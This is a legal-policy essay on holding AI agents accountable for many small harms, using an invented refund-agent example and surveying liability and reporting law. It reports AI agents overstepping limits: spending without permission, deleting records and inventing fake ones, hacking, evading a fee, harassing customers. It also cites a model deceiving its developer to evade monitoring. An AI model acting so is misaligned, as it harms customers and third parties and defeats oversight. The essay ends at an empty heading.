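# Accountability for repeated small harms by autonomous AI agents

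## Why many small harms by one agent matter when each is trivial

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human review. It might book travel, write and run code, or settle customers' complaints. Agents make mistakes, and many are minor, such as charging a customer money she doesn't owe or failing to give her a refund she is due. Courts and regulators mostly leave such errors alone because pursuing one costs more than it recovers. But an agent can make the same minor error thousands of times, affecting thousands of people, while each case remains minor.

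In *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, Lu (2024) compared legal rules in the United States, the European Union and Japan. She argues that harms from AI are often small and invisible, so they can accumulate without regulators noticing, and that the rules she examined either miss some kinds of harm or disregard their cumulative effect. After 4,000 trivial accidents, there may be no victim who complains and no event to investigate, as there would be after one serious accident.

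### The basic terms

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as an AI that plans towards goals, adapts as it goes and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files, using the web or handing tasks to other agents. A chatbot only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent also has "scaffolding", which is software that connects it to outside tools such as a web browser, according to the think tank Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025).

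The model is the trained network inside the agent. It is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and is easy to copy. Each running copy is an instance, with its own instructions, memory and tools. A company can start thousands of instances without training the model again, so one model can act in thousands of places at once. People usually speak of instances as one agent when they share a model, a set of instructions and a job. This boundary is loose, though. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that even today a "single" agent is often an ensemble of instances running on several models.

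The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work. Other parties are often involved between them. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026), a law review article, describes a hypothetical case in which Meta releases a model to the public, a healthcare company adapts it, a hospital licenses it and a clinician uses it on a patient. If something goes wrong, any of the four might be accountable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this spread of responsibility, and the difficulty of tracing a harm to a particular design choice, as reasons to doubt that existing liability rules will be adequate.

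A legal threshold is the level of damage, fault or seriousness at which a law allows a claim or penalty, or requires a report. A small harm is one that, taken alone, is too minor to meet any such threshold or to be worth suing over. Whether a harm is worth suing over depends on the cost of proof as well as the loss. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* gives the example of a valid claim for $100,000, which is worth bringing if the lawsuit costs $30,000 but not if it costs $200,000. Proving what an algorithm did can take expert witnesses and elaborate testing, so the losses that are "too small to sue over" may be larger for AI than for a broken toaster.

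The baseline rate is how often the same harm occurs when a competent person or an accepted system does the same work. A pattern exists when one agent causes one kind of harm more often than the baseline rate and chance can explain.

### A refund agent at 2,000 businesses

In an invented example, one agent handles refund requests for 2,000 businesses, each of which receives 500 requests a month. The agent wrongly refuses 0.4% of them, while human staff doing the same work wrongly refuse 0.2%. Each wrong refusal by the agent costs the customer $6 on average.

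| Per month | All 2,000 businesses | One business |
|---|---|---|
| Refund requests | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Wrong refusals by the agent | 4,000 | 2 |
| Wrong refusals at the human rate | 2,000 | 1 |
| Customers' losses with the agent | $24,000 | $12 |
| Customers' losses at the human rate | $12,000 | $6 |

A manager at one of these businesses may see two wrong refusals in a month when her staff would have made one, and the extra refusal could easily be chance. Each refused customer loses only about the price of a sandwich. Only someone who can compare the records of all 2,000 businesses can notice all 4,000 wrong refusals.

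*'AI won'* (Hindustan Times, July 2026) relays a customer's account of spending twenty minutes with a food-order chatbot over an ₹820 refund that he never got, though the newspaper had not verified the account. The Better Business Bureau, a North American consumer organisation, received 22,351 complaints that mentioned AI or automation in 2023 and 33,809 in 2025, many of them about online retail, according to KRCU's *Consumer Handbook* (2026). *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that, from 1 January, businesses in California must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back. None of these sources gives the rate at which agents wrongly refuse refunds, so the 0.4% and the 0.2% remain assumptions. A customer who reaches a person after 15 minutes still does not know that 3,999 others had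 the same trouble.

### Three reasons a pattern matters

Sometimes small harms matter only because they add up. Suppose someone loads last year's returns policy into a refund agent's instructions. The agent applies it faithfully, and 4,000 customers lose $6 each before anyone replaces the document. A competent clerk with the same document would have refused the same customers. The agent has no bad tendency, and no worse harm will follow, but the customers have still lost $24,000 in total and need compensation.

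A pattern can also be evidence of a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. In that case, the total harm may hardly matter. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent assigned to reduce customer cancellations. It discovers that aggressive, guilt-laden messages lower cancellations and escalates into harassment. If the deployer notices after thirty customers, none of whom has lost any money, sending each a few dollars would leave the main problem in place, because the agent has found a method that works by its own measure and will presumably use it on the next person who tries to leave. The fitting response is to correct the agent by giving it new instructions, changing its measure of success, or retraining it, which means changing the model's weights or the software around it.

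The remaining reason is that small harms may precede larger ones. OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent a user's money without permission. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) adds that the same failure of safeguards might have allowed much larger losses. This single event didn't add up to a large total, and it is weak evidence of a stable tendency. It is still alarming, because the safeguard that failed was presumably also the one protecting larger sums. It calls for precautions, such as a spending cap or a rule that a person approves each purchase. The deployer has to take them before knowing whether a larger loss would occur, so the argument for precaution depends partly on the factual question of how well small failures predict large ones.

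Compensation, correction and precaution can all apply to the refund agent at once, but each concerns different decisions. Compensation concerns all 4,000 refusals, since the businesses owe those customers their money whether or not human staff would have made as many mistakes. Correction concerns the 2,000 refusals above the human rate. If the agent did no worse than staff, there would be no pattern and not much ground for calling it defective, though 2,000 people a month would still be owed a refund. Precaution concerns what else the agent may decide. If the same businesses put it in charge of warranty claims worth $600 each, the same error rate on the same volume would cost customers $2.4 million a month.

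Repaying customers, repairing the agent and taking it off warranty claims are separate remedies, and none of them replaces the others. A business that repays the customers its agent wrongly refused last month still has an agent that will wrongly refuse two more this month. If the developer repairs the agent, last month's customers are still unpaid. Taking the agent off warranty claims neither repays those customers nor repairs the agent.

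Spread over a million requests, the $24,000 in losses comes to 2.4 cents a request, and the agent may well save more than that, which is a reason not to ban it. But the savings go to the businesses, while the losses fall on 4,000 particular customers. The savings also don't change the disposition or the warranty claims.

### What differs from a careless employee or a faulty product

A clerk who takes ten minutes over each refund request handles about 1,000 a month. If she wrongly refuses 0.4% of them, she wrongs four customers a month, and she would need more than eighty years to wrong the 4,000 that the refund agent wrongs in one month. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* draws the same contrast between a doctor, who might be negligent towards one patient at a time, and a negligently designed algorithm, which could affect thousands.

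Copies of one model tend to go wrong in the same way, unlike a firm's thousand clerks, who can handle just as many requests but make different mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured this tendency by having one instance of a model hand its work to a second instance of the same model. The evaluation covered 18,000 tasks and was scored by fixed rules rather than by an AI judge. Both instances failed on 90.0% of the tasks where at least one failed. If two workers each failed independently on one task in ten, that figure would be only about 5%.

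Part of that link could arise because the second instance inherits problems left by the first, so the researchers also tried a different model in the second position. The association dropped significantly, which suggests that the shared model accounts for much of the link. This is a preprint about one mid-sized model, and the researchers warn that figures like the 90% depend partly on how often each instance fails. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports correlated errors among agents that work together. If the preprint's result carries over to refunds, a business that has a second copy of the agent review the first copy's refusals will catch far fewer of the wrong ones than it expects.

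When the same agent serves many businesses, one update can in principle correct an error at all of them by the next morning, whereas a firm would have to instruct a thousand clerks one at a time. But somebody has to find the cause of the error first, and legal procedure is slow. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats the mismatch between legal processes and the speed and scale of agents as a governance failure with real consequences. If the first customer gets a hearing after three months, the agent will have wrongly refused about 12,000 people by then.

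The agent's victims never meet because they are spread two to a business, whereas a careless clerk's victims shop at one store and complain to one manager. As Interface notes, people do not always know that they are dealing with an agent, so they may not know that one has harmed them. Many will also keep quiet. *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks*, a vendor's press release in the directory of the human-resources association SHRM, reports that 29% of customers tell the company after a bad experience and 30% tell nobody. A vendor's figures on bad experiences in general are a weak guide to wrongful refusals, but if 29% of victims complained, the average business would hear from fewer than one of its two victims each month.

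Reviewing individual decisions more closely might not help much either. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, discusses a coding agent that deleted 1,206 executive records from a database and invented thousands of fake ones, through a series of steps that each looked plausible at the time. His examples each concern one long task that ends in disaster, while the refund agent's errors are spread across many tasks. The reviewer's difficulty is similar, because each refusal comes with a plausible reason and only the total looks wrong. Public records of AI failures may not show the total. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records, merges all reports of one event into a single record, even for a campaign with many traces. That is a reasonable way to study kinds of failure, but readers can't tell from a count of such records whether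 a failure hurt one person or 4,000.

An AI agent that repeats a small harm is more like a faulty product than a clerk. A bad batch of kettles also puts the same defect into thousands of kitchens whose owners don't know each other. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products more than people commonly assume. The developer chooses the training data and safeguards, is generally in the best position to prevent harm, and can spread the cost of harm across customers through the price. He therefore thinks the law of negligence and defective products should be adjusted rather than replaced wholesale.

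This is persuasive on the question of who should pay, but he concedes that a victim may be unable to tell whether a harm came from poor development or from the unavoidable imperfection of a good system. The refund agent, for example, makes 2,000 more wrong refusals a month than staff would, but because this excess exists only in the total, no single customer can show that a human would have treated her better.

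A kettle also stays the same, so an engineer can take it apart a year later and find the faulty switch. With an agent, the deployer can delete the instances, the developer can update the model overnight, and either can redeploy it after a withdrawal, perhaps under a new name. Arbel and colleagues open their article with a story set in 2030, in which a household asks an agent to speed up its internet connection. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's access point. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the routing. Their remedy starts by distinguishing thin identity, which links an agent's action to a responsible human, from thick identity, which picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with stable goals.

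If the refund agent's developer replaces the model on the first of every month, each month's 4,000 refusals belong to a version that is no longer running, and the new version starts with a clean record unless an identifier links it to the previous version's record.

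## Where legal thresholds lie and how the law joins small acts

If the agent wrongly refuses a customer's $6 refund, she has a valid legal claim against the business, because contract law sets no minimum debt. She still won't sue, mostly because going to court costs more than $6 and partly because judges have always had ways to dismiss trivial disputes. A regulator could step in, but the laws that require AI developers to report incidents apply only to much greater harms.

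### Trifles and the price of a claim

The oldest of these thresholds is the maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, or "the law does not concern itself with trifles." The US Supreme Court treats it as a background principle that applies to every statute unless the legislature indicates otherwise. It often comes up in wage disputes. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the Court let employers disregard a few seconds or minutes of work beyond the scheduled hours.

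A trifle that recurs every day is harder to dismiss. Douglas Troester, a shift supervisor at Starbucks, regularly spent four to ten minutes closing the shop after he clocked out. Over 17 months this came to 12 hours and 50 minutes, worth $102.67 at the minimum wage. In 2018 the California Supreme Court refused to let Starbucks dismiss that time as a trifle. Federal courts are more willing to apply the maxim to wages, but they too consider how much unpaid time there was in total, how regularly it occurred, and how hard it would have been to record. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a 1992 tax case. It didn't decide whether each of the chewing-gum maker Wrigley's minor activities in Wisconsin was trivial, because together they clearly were not.

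So the maxim is a weak defence to a claim over repeated small harms, at least when one victim suffers all of them. Troester could add up his own minutes, but each of the refund agent's customers has only a single $6 loss.

Cost would stop her before the maxim did. California's small-claims courts, which are among the cheaper places to sue, charge $30 to file a claim of up to $1,500. That is five times her loss, and she would get it back only if she won. People do sue over somewhat larger sums. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a passenger went to an online tribunal in British Columbia because the airline's chatbot had misdescribed its rules on bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity, but it lost, and the passenger won about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.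 The tribunal decided only his claim, and it had no reason to find out how many other passengers had received the same wrong answer.

### What developers must report

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system (usually its developer) must report any "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. Article 3(49) defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

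- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of infrastructure.

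The item on fundamental rights is the only one that mentions neither a death nor the word "serious". An AI system that rejected a single job applicant because of her ethnicity might therefore trigger a report even if she lost little. It would be hard to argue that a $6 refund raises a question of fundamental rights. The refund agent falls outside Article 73 anyway, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and policing but not customer service.

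The reporting duty also applies to almost nothing yet. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses on that list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys. Article 73 depends on those rules, so in practice it will have little effect until those dates. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents, defined the same way, to the EU's AI Office.

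California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (those trained with the most computing power) to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident".

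Under that last phrase, small harms cannot be added together to reach the threshold. The refund agent costs customers $288,000 a year, so it would need almost 3,500 years to reach $1 billion, and even then no single incident would have cost more than a few dollars. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

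Congress hasn't passed a federal equivalent. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could ask a court to block a model only over a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law firm Baker Botts points out in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed, including agents breaking into other companies' systems, caused damage on that scale.

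High thresholds suit the purpose of these laws. The legislators were worried about bioweapons and large cyberattacks, and an emergency office that received reports of every wrong refund would soon stop reading them. But nobody has written a lower tier for harms that matter only when there are many of them.

### Rules that add small acts together

Outside AI law, legislators and judges have often dealt with acts that look harmless one at a time. Their rules for joining such acts differ in what must stay the same from one act to the next and in what the defendant must have known or intended.

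| Rule | What it adds together | State of mind required | What the refund case lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile work environment (US) | Acts that make up one worker's environment | Bias as the reason for the acts | One victim of many acts |
| Protection from Harassment Act 1997 (UK) | Two acts towards one person, or one towards each of several | Knew or ought to have known; with several victims, also an intent to persuade | Conduct bad enough to be harassment |
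| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US) | Losses within a year, up to a $5,000 minimum | Intentional access | Any hacking |
| Unfair practices (US) | Small harms to many consumers | None | A regulator that has all the records |
| Class action (US) | Claims that share a common question | Depends on the claim | One defendant who clearly owes all the customers |

Abner Morgan, a Black electrician, sued the railway company Amtrak over years of what he described as racist treatment. He had 300 days to file a complaint, and much of the conduct was older than that. In *National Railroad Passenger Corp. v. Morgan* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a firing or a refused promotion is a discrete act with its own deadline. A hostile environment claim, however, rests on "the cumulative effect of individual acts", any one of which may be lawful alone. A worker can therefore sue over the whole period if one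 contributing act falls within the deadline. In deciding whether Morgan's older and newer incidents formed a single claim, the Court noted that they were of the same type, happened fairly often and involved the same managers.

The refund agent's errors are also of one type and happen all the time. But Morgan was the victim of every act in his case, while the refund agent wrongly refuses 4,000 different customers once each. Hostile environment law also covers only severe or pervasive harassment connected with race, sex or another protected characteristic. An agent that assigned shifts and sent the same employee a demeaning message about her age every week would fit that law much better. Her employer probably couldn't avoid liability by showing that a different instance had written each message, because the claim concerns the environment she worked in.

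In the UK, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 prohibits a person from pursuing a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment of another and that the person "knows or ought to know" amounts to harassment. For a single victim, a course of conduct means conduct on at least two occasions. In 2005 Parliament added a version for two or more victims, which needs only one occasion for each but also requires an intention to persuade someone either not to do something they are entitled to do or to do something they are not obliged to do.

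British judges have already considered how this Act applies to automated letters. After Lisa Ferguson left British Gas for another supplier, the company spent months sending her bills she didn't owe and threatening to cut off her gas and report her to credit agencies. British Gas argued that she need not have taken the letters as seriously as letters from a person, because a computer had generated them. In 2009 the Court of Appeal refused to throw out her claim. Lord Justice Jacob observed that real people program the computer and enter material into it. The court was deciding only whether the claim could go to trial, not whether she had suffered harassment, but the judges gave the company's argument about the computer very little weight.

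The retention agent in *Who Owns This Agent?*, which sends guilt-laden messages to customers who try to cancel, could make its deployer liable for harassment. Two sufficiently nasty messages to one customer would be a course of conduct. One message to each of thirty customers might be too, because the deployer intended to dissuade them from leaving, which they were entitled to do. The dispute would then be about whether the deployer ought to have known what the messages were like. The refund agent's deployers face less risk, because a polite, mistaken refusal isn't harassment. British courts require conduct grave enough to be a crime.

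### Hacking losses and the AI Agent Accountability Act

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bases its threshold on total loss rather than the number of acts. A victim of unauthorised access usually qualifies to sue by showing "loss to 1 or more persons during any 1-year period" totalling at least $5,000. In *Creative Computing v. Getloaded.com* (2004), a federal appeals court held that this minimum applies to a year's losses and not to each intrusion, so a victim can add up the losses from many small intrusions.

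The same sentence of the Act also counts losses from "a related course of conduct" affecting other computers, but only in proceedings that the United States brings. Suppose an agent breaks into fifty small websites and each owner spends $400 on cleaning up. A federal prosecutor can count all $20,000, but no owner can use this provision to add the other 49 losses to her own. Prosecutors can also rely on damage to ten or more computers within a year, with no minimum dollar amount. Congress did not make that alternative available to private plaintiffs.

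Some recent incidents fit this pattern. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' actions, which ranged from using exposed credentials to spamming websites. Reports also describe more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. According to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had evaded a fee for public data on a state government website. A victim of one such act would have trouble showing a $5,000 loss.

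She would have even more trouble proving intent. The Act prohibits intentional access without authorisation, and Dickinson Wright point out that this is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. California has its own computer-crime statute with no $5,000 minimum, and the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under it. But plaintiffs there generally still have to show knowing access.

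Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to change the requirement of intent with their AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. On this description, the operator would have to know that it was running the agent but wouldn't have to intend the break-in. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack. The federal and state attorneys general could also go to court to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

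The bill is not law. Congress was out of session until after the November elections, according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. On 18 November the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), still listed it among proposals for the next Congress. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the senators will have to reintroduce this one unless it passes before then.

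It would not help the refund customers, because refusing a refund isn't hacking. It might help the owners of the fifty websites, depending on how much of the older Act it keeps. If it keeps the $5,000 minimum, an owner with a $400 loss will be in the same position as she is now. The attorneys general might be able to do more for her, since an attempted hack need not have caused any loss. But Hawley seems to have larger harms in mind. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he spoke the day before the announcement of products that cause "significant harm and damage", and his examples were an agent crashing a hospital emergency room and one shutting down a bank.

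Representative Lori Trahan's rival bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Crowell & Moring describe both this bill and the Hawley-Murphy bill as ways to sue over hacking.

### Small harms to many consumers

American consumer-protection law fits the refund agent best. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" practices. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. In its 1980 policy statement, the FTC explained that an injury may be substantial "if it does a small harm to a large number of people".

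In the 1980s, the pest-control company Orkin raised the annual fee for renewing termite guarantees on more than 200,000 contracts, though it had promised customers that the fee would stay fixed. The increase was small for each household but brought in more than $7 million. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's order against Orkin in 1988, rejecting the argument that the injury was insubstantial because each customer lost little. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended harm, so it avoids the intent problem that arises in hacking claims.

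The refund agent's supplier has reason to worry under these rules. In a year, 48,000 customers lose $288,000 between them, and they can't avoid errors they can't predict. The supplier's best defence would be the agent's benefits. It could argue that staff would have made half of the errors anyway, and that the agent answers customers in seconds. But only benefits to consumers or competition count, so the defence is weaker if the 2,000 businesses keep the savings.

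The FTC would probably have to act against the supplier, because two wrong refusals a month at one shop hardly amount to a practice. It has successfully sued intermediaries before. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), an appeals court held a company liable for a website that let anybody create cheques without proving the bank account was theirs. Fraudsters stole the money, but the company had built and kept running the system that made the theft easy.

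The FTC could still fail to learn of the pattern or decide not to pursue it, and then nothing would happen under the FTC Act, because private citizens can't sue under it. The FTC is interested in AI companies. Lau and colleagues report that in October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. But $6 refunds don't get the news coverage that security incidents do.

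Getting the money back is also difficult. Since *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the FTC can no longer obtain refunds for consumers by seeking an injunction. Unless the company has broken a specific rule, the FTC generally has to win an administrative case first and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. An agent's unintended error probably doesn't meet that standard. The FTC could get the agent corrected while last year's 48,000 customers got no refund, unless a state attorney general with broader powers took up their case.

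In a class action, one customer sues on behalf of everybody with the same claim. In a 2004 case with a potential class of 17 million people, Judge Richard Posner wrote that without a class action there would be no lawsuits at all, because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30".

A federal judge will allow a class action for damages only if the class is too large for separate suits to be practical and if the questions its members share outweigh the ones they don't. The second condition is easier to meet when one model makes all the decisions, as the refund agent's does. If the developer trained it badly, that fact bears on every refusal. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), by contrast, about 1.5 million women failed to get a class action over pay and promotion because thousands of managers had made the decisions at their own discretion.

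Other questions, such as who was due a refund, have to be answered customer by customer. One customer returned her shoes on day 29 of a 30-day return period, while another had worn his to a wedding. The refund customers also have trouble finding a defendant. Each business wrongs about 24 customers a year, fewer than the 40 or so that judges usually expect in a class. Only the supplier is connected to all 48,000 customers, but they have no contract with it. US courts are generally reluctant to let people recover purely financial losses, through negligence or product liability, from a company they never dealt with.

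A contract term can block even a sound class action. *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) began with $30.22 in sales tax on a phone AT&T had advertised as free. The Supreme Court held that companies can enforce contract terms that require each customer to arbitrate alone and forbid class actions. Any of the 2,000 businesses could put such a term in its conditions of sale.

### Rules that make a pattern reportable

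These rules help only after somebody has noticed the pattern. In product safety, legislators have sometimes made manufacturers responsible for noticing it.

Article 88 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation is the clearest example. A manufacturer must report "any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents" that are not serious, if the increase could significantly affect the balance of the device's benefits and risks and could make the risks to health or safety unacceptable. The manufacturer must state in advance how often it expects such incidents, over what period it will count them, and how it will decide that an increase is significant. The authorities can then make their own assessment and order the manufacturer to act.

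Suppose a hospital pump gives a false alarm once every 1,000 hours, as its manufacturer expected, and a software update raises the rate to three. Each false alarm wastes a minute of a nurse's time and harms nobody. But nurses who hear too many false alarms start ignoring real ones, so the manufacturer may well have to report the increase, even though it would never have to report any one alarm on its own.

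A similar rule for refunds would apply without proof of intent or of repeated harm to the same victim, but it would depend heavily on the expected rate of wrongful refusals the supplier wrote down. If that rate were 0.2%, the agent's actual 0.4% would be a doubling, and the supplier would have to report it once it had enough data. If the expected rate were 0.4%, there would be no increase to report, and the agent could go on wrongly refusing 4,000 customers a month indefinitely. Trend reporting works well for finding products that get worse but poorly for finding those that were bad from the start. This is tolerable for medical devices because the manufacturer must show before sale that the benefits outweigh the risks. A refund agent's supplier has no such duty, so an Article 88 for refunds would need a baseline from another source, such as the error rate of human staff.

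Section 37 of the US Consumer Product Safety Act requires a manufacturer to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission if at least three lawsuits over a "particular model" of its product end in a settlement or a win for the plaintiff within the same two-year period. The report is due within 30 days of the third such outcome. Only lawsuits over a death or grievous bodily injury count, so small harms can't add up to a reportable pattern under Section 37. The count also leaves out harms to people who don't sue.

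Parts of its design would still be useful for AI agents. Settlements count toward the total, so a manufacturer can't keep it at zero by settling every case. Congress also defined products as the same model if they share the characteristics that could affect safety, such as the design and the warnings. That definition works for products like kettles, but a retrained agent arguably has a new design each time, in which case every update would reset the count to zero.

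Section 15 of the same Act sets no fixed count. Manufacturers must report defects that could create a substantial risk of injury, and a risk can be substantial because of "the pattern of defect" or the number of products sold, among other factors. Larger carmakers must send the US road-safety regulator quarterly totals of consumer complaints, warranty claims and property-damage claims. A complaint doesn't have to be serious to be counted, and the regulator can look for patterns itself.

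The EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no real equivalent to the trend-reporting rule in Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation. An AI system that is itself a medical device comes under Article 88 like any other device, and California has a system of notices for driverless cars that break traffic rules. Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that it still complies with the Act. A provider that did this properly would notice a rising rate of minor errors, but Article 72 doesn't require it to report the rise to anybody.

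Article 73 also sets a two-day reporting deadline for a "widespread infringement". This term from EU consumer law can include the same unlawful practice by the same operator in at least three member states, if it harms people's collective interests. It covers, for example, a retailer overcharging customers in several countries. But the term seems to affect only the deadline. Providers only have to report serious incidents, so a provider whose system overcharged people all over Europe by €6 would apparently have nothing to report.

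In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed something slightly closer to a pattern rule. He introduced his AI AGENT Act in July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* summarises an earlier draft, which would require online platforms to admit agents that act for their users. A platform could block an agent only if the agent was unregistered, if the user withdrew consent, or if the agent "repeatedly enables malicious activity". The agent's provider would have to register with the FTC and keep real-time records that the user could review. The draft considers repetition and requires records, but enabling malicious activity is much worse than mishandling refunds, and a platform that blocked an agent wouldn't have to tell a regulator.

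The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced models, might be another place to address repeated small harms. Trahan is reworking it to expand the reporting of safety incidents, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A duty to report significant increases in minor incidents could be added in a paragraph. However, the law firm's summary of the existing bill and the press accounts of the new one are both about safety and catastrophic risk, so a provision on small consumer losses would be unusual.

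### Whether existing liability law is enough

Many lawyers think courts can already deal with AI agents. Dickinson Wright note that the usual American statement of the rules treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent, so a company can't plead that its software acted on its own. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie (2026), finds that accountability generally falls on the people and companies behind the agent. California has put part of this into a statute, AB 316. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that under the statute, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't rely on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

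This is correct but doesn't much help the refund customer. Nobody doubts that the business owes her $6, but she would not sue for it even if the law on who is responsible were flawless.

Herbosch makes a more interesting case for existing law, because he is concerned with incentives as well as blame. If developers expect to pay for the harm they cause, they will spend money on preventing it. One tool he discusses is the Learned Hand test, under which a defendant is negligent only if prevention would have cost less than the expected harm. Say that repairing the refund agent costs $50,000. Across all the shops that use it, its errors beyond those human staff would make cost customers $144,000 a year, so a supplier that doesn't repair it is negligent. At a single shop, those excess errors cost customers only $72 a year, so a shopkeeper who declines to spend $50,000 on the repair is not negligent.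 The result depends on whether the court counts the harm to one shop's customers or to every shop's.

He also has an answer for the customer who can't show that a human would have treated her better. In some medical cases, when nobody can tell whether proper treatment would have saved the patient, courts award the full harm multiplied by the probability that the doctor's mistake caused it. Half of the refund agent's wrong refusals would have happened with human staff, so in a claim against the supplier, each customer would get half of her $6. The 4,000 customers would together get $12,000 a month, which is exactly the excess loss. This gives the supplier the right incentive if all 4,000 customers are in court. Otherwise it doesn't help, because customers who wouldn't sue for $6 won't sue for $3 either.

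Herbosch concedes that existing law doesn't give developers enough incentive. He suggests treating bad training data like a fault on a production line, so that the developer would be liable without proof of carelessness. Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin have proposed a related change in their AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and allow product liability claims against the companies behind them (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Either change would make a claim easier to win, which would help someone with a broken leg a lot but make very little difference to someone who has lost $6.

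Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, thinks the law of negligence needs a larger adjustment. Developers can defend themselves by arguing that they could not have foreseen the particular way an agent went wrong. Abungu replies that agents are opaque partly because developers choose performance over predictability, and that developers shouldn't benefit from the surprises that result, so courts should accept that broad categories of harm are foreseeable. This seems right, and it is easier to accept when the harm is repeated, since a developer that has seen the figures can hardly argue that the 4,000th wrong refusal was unforeseeable. But Abungu limits the proposal to personal injury, which excludes the purely economic loss that the refund customers suffer.

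Yao thinks the hard part is dividing responsibility between the user and the developer. In one of his cases, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao would have courts search the log of the interaction for the point at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised. That should work well for the Davos case, because there is an identifiable departure. An agent that wrongly refuses a refund does not depart from what it was authorised to do, since refusing refunds is part of its job. A court would instead have to compare thousands of logs, which may be in 2,000 places. Yao's proposed standard of care for developers includes keeping such logs, so they would at least be available to compare.

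Contracts can shift the cost away from developers, who Herbosch thinks should bear most of it. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make the business customer "solely responsible" when the AI makes a mistake. If the refund agent's supplier used the same terms, the cost of the agent's errors would fall on 2,000 businesses that can hardly notice the pattern and can't retrain the model.

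## How to tell a pattern from chance

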